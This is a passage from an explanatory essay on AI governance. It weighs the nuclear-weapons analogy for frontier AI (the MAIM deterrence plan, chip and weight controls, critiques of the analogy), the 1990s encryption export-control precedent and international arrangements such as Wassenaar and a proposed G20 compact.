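*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn the comparison into policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and now leads AI at Meta. Their plan for superintelligence has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

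The deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy* adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because each could still destroy the other in return. The paper calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country close to building superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it succeeds and keeps control, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Either way, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. A country that expects this should not try to race ahead alone. The paper argues that the major powers are already in this position.

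Under MAIM, a state has to act before a rival's project succeeds, so it must know how far the project has got, whereas a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate. When Hendrycks presented the plan in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a reader objected that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of large data centre campuses to attack. Bombing the campuses would do more lasting damage, but it could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

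Nonproliferation is about keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It covers three things:

- **Chips.** Governments would license exports of advanced chips and keep track of where they are, much as they do with fissile material. Security features in the chips could help to confirm their location.
- **Weights.** Developers would protect the weights of their most capable models against spies, hackers and their own staff.
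- **Access.** Developers would build safeguards into hosted models and vet customers who want the most dangerous biological or cyber abilities. The authors prefer making developers liable for harm to a licensing system.

The Commerce Department has tried to control all three. But its June order on access was much cruder than this plan, which would have let a Canadian use Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet.

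Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home so that the United States depends less on Taiwan. This is in tension with deterrence, because a rival may not be able to tell whether a country is strengthening its economy or racing for superintelligence.

### Where the comparison holds

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI models | Fit |
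|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Thousands of advanced chips for training | Fairly good |
| Cost of copying | Every bomb needs more fissile material | Almost nothing for someone who has the weights | Poor |
| Detection from outside | Enrichment plants, radiation and test explosions are hard to hide | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not | Partial |
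| Peaceful use | None to speak of for warheads; the materials can fuel reactors | Most use is peaceful | Poor for warheads, better for materials |
| Value to defenders | Deterrence | Finding and fixing flaws, analysing attacks | Poor for cyber |
| Owner | Governments | Mostly private companies | Poor |

The comparison is most useful for chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, the factories are enormously expensive, and customs officers can stop shipments. But the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as developers improve their methods, while physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon. Chips are also reusable, whereas a bomb uses up its material. A government that wanted to keep a particular AI ability scarce would therefore have to keep tightening its chip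 controls.

The comparison fails once a model exists, because the model is easy to copy and move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Its owner can copy it any number of times, send it over the internet, and rent the chips to run it. A stolen warhead design is a closer equivalent than a bomb, but the thief would still need uranium to build the weapon. The spread of open-weight models has already made such copying a practical problem.

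The comparison with nuclear weapons partly holds for detection. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips are training a hacking model or forecasting the weather. Outside estimates of how much computing a developer has used are also unreliable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends heavily on states knowing these things about their rivals.

Weapons language seems most misleading when it obscures the model's value to defenders. A software company can use Mythos Preview to fix the flaws an attacker would have used, whereas a city cannot use a warhead to make itself bombproof. A government that denies the model to everyone also prevents defenders from using it to fix those flaws. Biology may be closer to the nuclear case for the reason Amodei gave, that people cannot protect their bodies as quickly as they can patch a browser. Yet the strongest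 public evidence of danger so far is about cyberattacks, where the comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker.

Ownership affects what a government can do. Until 1964, American companies could not own the enriched uranium in their reactors. The Pentagon, by contrast, is a customer of the companies that own Claude and GPT, so it has had to argue with them about contract terms.

### Objections and replies

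*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The usual objections to the analogy concern the differences in the table, especially that AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are not. Critics add that AI develops too quickly for international institutions to keep up, and that countries do not agree on how dangerous it is. The destruction of Hiroshima in 1945, by contrast, showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Most of the works that consider an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement.

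Some researchers think the technical problems are manageable. Hatz cites a 2023 paper in which Mauricio Baker argued that an AI treaty might become no harder to verify than some nuclear treaties, if countries concentrated on chips and developed verification methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that nuclear history has no close parallel to the release of a model's weights.

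Hatz defends the comparison without assuming that AI is similar to nuclear technology. She argues that nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of bold proposals, and warnings about what fails. One warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than 20 years later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. A plan to restrict AI that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason the Baruch Plan did.

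The comparison also extends to secrecy. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, despite its tight security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that key ideas about powerful AI would leak too, so a developer should not put off safety research in the hope of a long lead.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the nuclear analogy, though imperfect, is useful because it deals with risks of comparable size and people in AI already understand it. That familiarity can also lead people to carry over assumptions that do not fit AI, such as that a government can count the weapons.

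Hatz's defence is convincing when applied to historians' work on why a particular treaty succeeded. It is less convincing for a remark like Ratcliffe's, which mentions nuclear weapons to convey seriousness without indicating which lesson to draw from them.

### The encryption precedent

US controls on encryption in the 1990s are a better guide to what happens when a government treats software as a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US intelligence agencies wanted to go on reading foreign messages, so the State Department kept most strong encryption software on the Munitions List, alongside missiles and tanks.

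Companies could generally export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

40-bit: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² keys

128-bit: 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys

A computer can try all of the roughly one trillion possible 40-bit encryption keys, but not the roughly 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to foreigners. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

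US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad over the internet in 1991, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Printed books did not need an export licence, so his supporters published PGP's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

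President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's dual-use list at the end of 1996. In January 2000 Commerce allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so the controls were costing American companies sales while doing little to keep encryption from foreigners. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption, Congress was considering bills to loosen the rules, and a federal appeals panel had ruled against the licences in *Bernstein*.

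The weak versions remained in software after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys.

Open-weight models resemble the encryption program PGP because people abroad can copy them freely and foreign developers make their own. The parallel is weaker for hosted models, which their developers can switch off, and for training. A capable programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but could not train a frontier model without a very large number of chips. Encryption is also mainly protective, since a criminal can use it to hide messages but not to break into a hospital's network.

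### International rules

The main international agreement on dual-use exports is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 member countries, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use technology. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government controls exports under its own laws and makes its own decisions about licences.

The Wassenaar lists do not appear to name any AI model or its weights. The United States added the Diffusion Rule's control on weights on its own. The closest entries on the lists date from 2013 and cover software specially designed or modified to generate or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. A general-purpose chatbot would be hard to fit into that description, but GPT-6 Cyber is a less clear case because OpenAI gave it extra training in writing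 exploits. Security researchers complained that the 2013 wording could force them to get a licence to report a flaw, and in 2017 the members added exceptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. Changes require consensus, so any member, including Russia, could block an entry for AI models.

Britain wants a broader agreement through the G20, the group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that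 the compact would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks.

These proposals are closer to safety regulation than to nonproliferation because none of them would restrict exports of chips or weights. They also depend on techniques that do not yet exist. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Governments could still agree to report incidents and let outsiders test models, both of which they already know how to do.
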